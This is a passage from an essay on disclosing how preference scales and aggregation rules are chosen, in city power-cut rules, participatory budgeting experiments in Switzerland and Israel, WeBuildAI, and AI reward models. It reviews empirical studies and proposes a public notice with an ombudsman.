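| Exchange rate | "We count €1 of benefit to a resident as much as €3 to a business. Rule C wins if the second figure is between €2 and about €3.20. Below that B wins, and above it A wins." |
| Table of winners | "Equal ranges: C. Equal variances: C. Equal euros: B. Euros adjusted for income, with an exponent of 1.3: A." |
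| List of extremes | "Residents' worst rule is B and their best is A. Businesses' worst is A and their best is B. The design team drew up the list of rules in March." |

The principle is the easiest to argue with. A woman who uses a ventilator at home could reply that moving her from B to A matters far more than moving a shop from A to B, so residents' gains should count for more. But she couldn't tell from the sentence that counting them just 6% more would make A win. She also couldn't tell from it what "worst rule" refers to. If the engineer adds rule D, the sentence is still true but the result changes. Some scales can't be put into a sentence like this at all. "The average squared distance of residents' scores from their mean counts as much as that of businesses" would mean nothing to most people.

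Readers learn much more from the exchange rate. In the earlier figures, a resident would pay €20 a month to move from their worst rule to their best, and a business would pay €60. The zero-one scale treats these two gains as equal. Readers can suggest a different rate and check whether it would change the winner.

Residents and business owners may still disagree about who gains. A business owner could call €3 to €1 a bias towards residents, while a resident could call it a fair correction for businesses having more money. They are comparing the city's scale with different alternatives, and a scale can favour someone only relative to another scale. The rate also looks like a measurement, although it depends partly on the list of rules. It doesn't reflect differences within a group, such as those between the woman with the ventilator and her neighbours. With ten groups instead of two, the city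 would need nine rates, and the value at which any one of them changed the winning rule would depend on the other eight.

A table of winners gives readers several alternatives and shows what each would change. To show who gains, it also needs a column explaining what each rule means for each group. Its main weakness is that someone picks the rows. If the city listed all six measures of spread from moral philosophy, rule C would win four rows. Three of those four measures always agree when there are only three options, so the city would overstate the support for rule C by counting one result three times.

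The list of extremes is the only form that would expose rule D, and readers can see from it whom to ask about the rule. Many readers would probably misjudge the list's effect, though. Including a disaster for businesses halves the weight businesses get, even though it looks considerate towards them.

A full list of the rules would also let people see which options are missing. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper about algorithms that assign students to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences can hold back progress towards social justice, and recommends more expressive kinds of participation. In the grid example, a patient might object that no rule on the list provides backup batteries. She can't express that by scoring A, B and C, whatever scale the city uses.

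| Form | Who gains | An alternative | What it would change | Someone who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | No | No | No | No |
| Principle | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Exchange rate | Yes, compared with counting euros equally | Yes | Yes | No |
| Table of winners | Only with an extra column | Yes | Yes | No |
| List of extremes | No | Partly | No | A name, but no duty to reply |

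These are guesses about a typical reader, and an experiment could prove them wrong. They suggest combining the forms in a short notice:

> To choose a rule for power cuts, we gave equal weight to residents' gain from moving from rule B to rule A and businesses' gain from moving from A to B. On that basis, rule C wins. A would win if residents' gains counted 6% more, and B would win if businesses' gains counted 50% more. The design team chose the rules we compared. Anyone affected can ask the energy ombudsman to repeat the calculation with another figure or another rule. The ombudsman must publish the result, with reasons, within 30 days.

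The last two sentences matter because no wording can oblige anyone to reply. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone can't settle what makes an AI system safe when the people affected want different things. They want developers to give those people a way to help set the criteria. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they treat dissent as feedback that democracies depend on, since it indicates that a rule needs changing. An ombudsman who has to redo the calculations would be more useful to dissenters than a comment box.

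Developers could write a similar principle for a reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that standard training favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Most users could understand that explanation and form an opinion about it. An exchange rate would be harder to publish, because the training measures each person's preferences in units of how inconsistent that person's choices are, and nobody has an intuition about such units.

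### What people choose when they judge compromises

A few experiments have tested which ways of combining preferences people find fair. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, recruited American adults through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They asked them to pick the "best compromise" from three health proposals that would affect three equally large groups. Depending on the version, the proposals reduced the cost of a medical visit, shortened waiting or travel times, or added years of life. One version had these savings per visit:

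| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding the gains favours Proposal 2, and multiplying them, as Nash's bargaining solution does, favours Proposal 3. In 18 scenarios where the two methods disagreed, participants who saw only numbers chose the option with the highest product in 116 of 216 responses (54%) and the one with the highest sum in 37 (17%). Other participants, who also saw charts, chose the option with the highest product between 67% and 76% of the time. The 76% figure came from a chart that Moore and colleagues had designed to illustrate the sum.

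This is good evidence that people dislike leaving one group with almost nothing, but it doesn't show that they prefer multiplying to adding. Moore and colleagues fixed the scale in advance by counting a dollar, a day or a year as worth the same to every group and giving every group the same fallback. If a participant thinks the first group is poorer, so that a dollar counts more than twice as much for it, adding the gains on her scale also favours Proposal 3. The same happens if she thinks the first few dollars matter much more to anyone than the last few. Since multiplying gains amounts to adding their logarithms, participants could have been adding gains measured on a different scale.

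Changing the fallback can also reverse the recommendation based on the product. Suppose every group would lose an existing $100 discount if they couldn't agree. Measured from that fallback, the gains are 101, 201 and 201 under Proposal 2, and 151 for each group under Proposal 3. Proposal 2 now has the higher product, at about 4.1 million against 3.4 million.

The experiment also shows that people struggle to compare options using numbers alone. In another set of scenarios, the same option had both the highest sum and the highest product. Without charts, participants chose it 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. With charts, they chose it between 64% and 76% of the time. A city that published only a table of scores could expect many readers to miss even an option that wins by both methods.

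Rosenfeld and Talmon (2021), in *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?*, found that people can say they favor one method but choose another in practice. They asked 100 students in Israel and Poland to imagine managing a shopping mall with a grant of 10 million shekels. A table listed how much each of five projects would raise the revenue of each of five shops. The students then chose from five packages of projects, each selected by a different method.

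The students chose the package with the highest product more often than the package with the highest sum, by 37% to 31% in Israel and 41% to 29% in Poland. But when they ranked three aims, they put maximizing the mall's total revenue first, with an average rank of about 1.5. The aim meant to describe the product, "equalizing the revenue boost among the stores", averaged 2.2 in Israel and 2.3 in Poland. The wording may explain part of the mismatch, as Rosenfeld and Talmon acknowledge, because a high product doesn't require equal gains. Either way, people who approve of a one-sentence principle may dislike what it leads to, so the city should publish the principle and its consequences together.

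Rosenfeld and Talmon's second experiment comes closest to testing a scale. It gave 80 students the votes of people in a small apartment building, who had each ticked two or three projects they wanted. A tick doesn't show how much a resident wanted a project, so the researchers converted the ticks into utilities in five ways. For 40 of the students, they selected packages by adding the residents' utilities, and for the other 40 by multiplying them.

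| What a resident gets from a package | Share of choices, utilities added | Share of choices, utilities multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if it funds at least one project they ticked | 40.5% | 5.8% |
| 1 for each project they ticked that it funds | 49% | 38.3% |
| The total cost of those projects | 3.3% | 21.6% |
| The square root of that cost | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| The cost of the most expensive one | 2% | 15% |

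The top row gives every resident the same maximum, 1, as the zero-one rule does. The next row lets someone who ticked three projects get up to 3, and someone who ticked two get up to 2. When utilities were added, students liked the packages that both scales produced, and few liked the packages produced by measuring a resident's benefit by what the projects cost. But they weren't shown the scales. The popularity of equal maximums fell sharply when utilities were multiplied instead, although those students still ranked "every voter should get at least one of her approved projects" near the top when they read it as a principle.

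It is hard to test which methods of combining preferences non-specialists prefer. According to *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016), a valid comparison of two methods would require participants to understand what each does with any set of votes. Logical principles are difficult to explain to people without training, so researchers show them examples instead, but a few examples can't establish which method people prefer overall.

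Evidence about normalization itself is missing. None of these experiments told participants that someone had rescaled people's scores, or asked them to choose between equal ranges and equal variances. In a simple first study, researchers could give some people the city's formula and others its notice, then ask who gains from the scale, what else the city could have done and which rule would then have won. Those questions have right answers for the grid, so the study would measure people's understanding rather than their own impression of it.

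### Understanding a rule

Most of the evidence on whether people understand such rules comes from cities that let residents vote on how to spend part of the budget. The usual rule funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The main alternative, the Method of Equal Shares, divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it out of their shares.

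In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023), 180 students in Zurich compared the results of the two rules for 24 imaginary projects. Of those who read how the rules work, 87% said they understood the usual rule well, but only 49% said the same of Equal Shares. The students still rated Equal Shares as fairer. On a scale from 1 to 5, its average rating rose from 3.61 before any explanation to 3.93 afterwards, while the usual rule stayed at about 3. Many people will evidently accept a rule they don't fully understand, so their acceptance is poor evidence that the rule was properly disclosed.

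The experiment also included a normalization that nobody asked the students about. They voted in six formats, five of which limited how many projects or points each voter could use. A ballot that gives everyone ten points makes each person's scores add up to the same total, as Sen's rule does. The sixth format let people select as many projects as they liked. They selected 10.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7, so one voter might cast 15 votes and another 6. The students recommended this format least, mainly because it didn't let them express their priorities clearly. Yang and colleagues don't list unequal influence among the main reasons.

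The Swiss city of Aarau used their early results when it let residents divide 50,000 francs among 33 projects in 2023. It chose ten-point ballots and the Equal Shares method, which it explained on its website before the vote. About 1,800 of roughly 22,000 residents took part. Equal Shares funded 17 projects, whereas the usual rule would have funded 7 that cost more on average. This comparison is a good model for disclosure because it shows what a specific alternative would change, and people can follow it without knowing the formula.

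### Being able to change it

People can understand a rule without having any power over it. The best-documented example in AI is WeBuildAI, which Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) developed with 412 Food Rescue. This Pittsburgh charity collects surplus food from shops and sends volunteers to deliver it to organizations that feed people. Sending it to the nearest organization saves the volunteers time, but the poorest neighbourhoods may be further away.

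The researchers recruited 23 staff members, donors, volunteers and people from recipient organizations, 15 of whom completed every session over a year. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, and a computer used the answers to build a model of that person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. For each donation, each person's model ranked all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings.

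Lee and colleagues asked participants how much influence each group should have. Averaging the answers gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Three staff members shared their 46%, so each had about eight times as much influence as each of the six donors. All but one participant wanted each group's weight to reflect its role, and almost all of them, including the donors, gave donors the lowest weight or one tied for lowest.

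But the researchers had already chosen the Borda count, which treats every step in a ranking as equally large. Participants heard a short, plain-language explanation of it, and several praised it as democratic or liked that every recipient got a score. When Lee and colleagues asked about alternatives, three had trouble thinking of any. One said, "I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be". These participants had spent hours on the system and could describe how it worked, but they couldn't dispute the scale because nobody had shown them another.

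The system did better at showing who gains. For each recommended recipient, the screen showed its score and its average ranking by each group. Seven participants asked to see every group's first choice too. Participants also saw graphs of each group's average priorities. One volunteer learned from the graphs that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, but trusted the charity less. Disclosure should make such judgments possible, even if they are uncomfortable for the organization. The volunteer hoped the staff would reconsider, but they had no duty to reply.

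A committee of 38 residents in the Swiss city of Winterthur had more control when it distributed 378,901 francs among 43 of 121 proposed cultural projects (Yang and Scheurer, 2025, *Komitee Equal Shares*). The organizers had drawn 250 residents by lot from the city's register; 42 agreed to join, and four later dropped out. The committee agreed on eight aims, such as encouraging curiosity and supporting newcomers, and each member divided 15 points among them. The results set the aims' weights, which ranged from 6% to 19%. The residents' individual votes then determined how half the budget was spent, and the points that small groups awarded on behalf of each aim determined the other half.

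The residents chose that split themselves. Their suggestions for the groups' share ranged from 20% to 80%, with a median of 50%. They effectively set an exchange rate between two kinds of judgment before seeing which projects would benefit. Groups for more important aims had more members and more points to award, so Yang and Scheurer avoided hidden multipliers and anyone could add up a project's points directly.

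When the results came out, "voting receipts" showed how much of each project's cost came from individuals and how much from groups. For example, a travelling puppet theatre got 37 points from individuals and 26 from groups, and needed both to win its 14,893 francs. Of the 32 residents who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their opportunities to take part.

Even with this control, some residents didn't fully understand the method. The organizers presented the results quickly at the end of a long day. One resident said that they hadn't quite understood the method but were glad that "somehow everything was taken into account". Another wanted to know how much weight the individual votes and the aims had carried, although the committee had set those weights. The receipts showed the results under the 50:50 split, but a resident who wanted to argue for 70:30 would also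 have needed to see which projects that split would fund.

Few AI projects give people even this much control. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers that describe their approach as participatory and found that most projects consult people about particular settings but don't let them make the main design decisions. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) warns that choosing the weights in weighted voting is subjective, and that sorting people's responses into categories gives power to whoever manages the project.

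More recent systems mostly leave the choice of scale to the people who run them. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) proposes training a reward model for each kind of stakeholder, but intentionally leaves open how to combine the models' scores into a decision. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems built from models that many people contribute, and suggests combining those models' rankings with a Borda count, as WeBuildAI did. It emphasizes that the researchers ran the systems themselves and didn't put any collective governance into practice. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a mathematical framework for collective control, doesn't count the developer as a stakeholder, because the developer ultimately decides how to combine everyone else's preferences.

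The developer should have to answer objections to its choice of scale. Suppose an AI company asks 1,000 members of the public to score possible answers from 0 to 10, and publishes the average score of each answer. Averaging gives less influence to people who avoid extreme scores, even though the averages look like raw results. If the company also published each person's scores, with names removed, outsiders could recalculate the ranking on another scale and tell everyone else what changed. The company would still need to commit in advance to responding.

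### Objections to disclosure

People who know the scale may exploit it. Residents can defeat rule C by understating how much they like it, and if a notice gives the margin of the result, they can work out roughly how much they need to understate. Something similar happened in Winterthur, where residents saw how many points the groups had awarded before casting their individual votes. One resident stopped voting for personal favourites, and another ignored projects with no chance of winning. After accounting for other influences, Yang and Scheurer found that residents were less likely to support a project if the groups had backed it more than its early ratings predicted.

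The Winterthur residents were responding to other people's points as well as to the rule. A city can separate the two by publishing the principle and the list of options before people score them, and the scores and margins only afterwards. This won't stop people from using what they learned when the next decision comes up. Keeping the formula secret has a drawback too, because some groups can still discover it. A business association can hire an economist to work it out and advise its members how to answer, while most tenants would go on reporting their preferences honestly.

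Another objection is that non-specialists' opinions about scales depend too much on presentation to be worth collecting. The evidence for this is fairly strong. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, charts raised support for the highest product from 54% to as much as 76%. In Zurich, students who saw how each rule had divided the money among districts and types of project lowered their fairness rating of the usual rule from about neutral to −0.31, on a scale from −2 to 2. Students who read how the usual rule worked raised their rating slightly, from 0.11 to 0.16. A staff member at 412 Food Rescue stressed poverty and income when she wrote down rules, but travel time when she compared individual cases.

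This is a good reason not to choose a scale by opinion poll, but a weaker reason to hide the scale from people, because an objection can be sound however someone came to think of it. If a patient points out that the city's scale treats losing her ventilator the same as closing a shop for the evening, the city has to decide whether she is right, regardless of which chart she was looking at. Presentation affects which objections occur to people, so it helps to show them both the general principle and its effect on each group.

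People may also care about outcomes and not about scales. In Zurich, students were more satisfied with a result when it included more of the projects they had voted for, and they rated the usual rule as fairer when more of their projects had won under it. But their fairness ratings of Equal Shares weren't significantly related to how many of their projects won, so people can apparently judge a method separately from their own success. In Winterthur, 15 of the 32 residents surveyed said the algorithm hadn't influenced their decisions, and some of them considered it fair anyway.

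If people mostly want to know about outcomes, a city can start with those and mention the scale only when it changes the outcome. That may be rare in some settings. Moore and colleagues compared adding with multiplying on 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom self-driving cars should save in a crash. The two methods disagreed on 89 of them. On the grid, where the outcome depends on the scale, the notice has to state only three rules and two percentages.

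A language model answers too many questions for anyone to list the outcomes. Its developer could instead retrain the reward model on another defensible scale, find prompts for which the highest-scoring answer changes, and publish a sample of these prompts with both answers. Users could then object to a particular answer without having to understand the scale.
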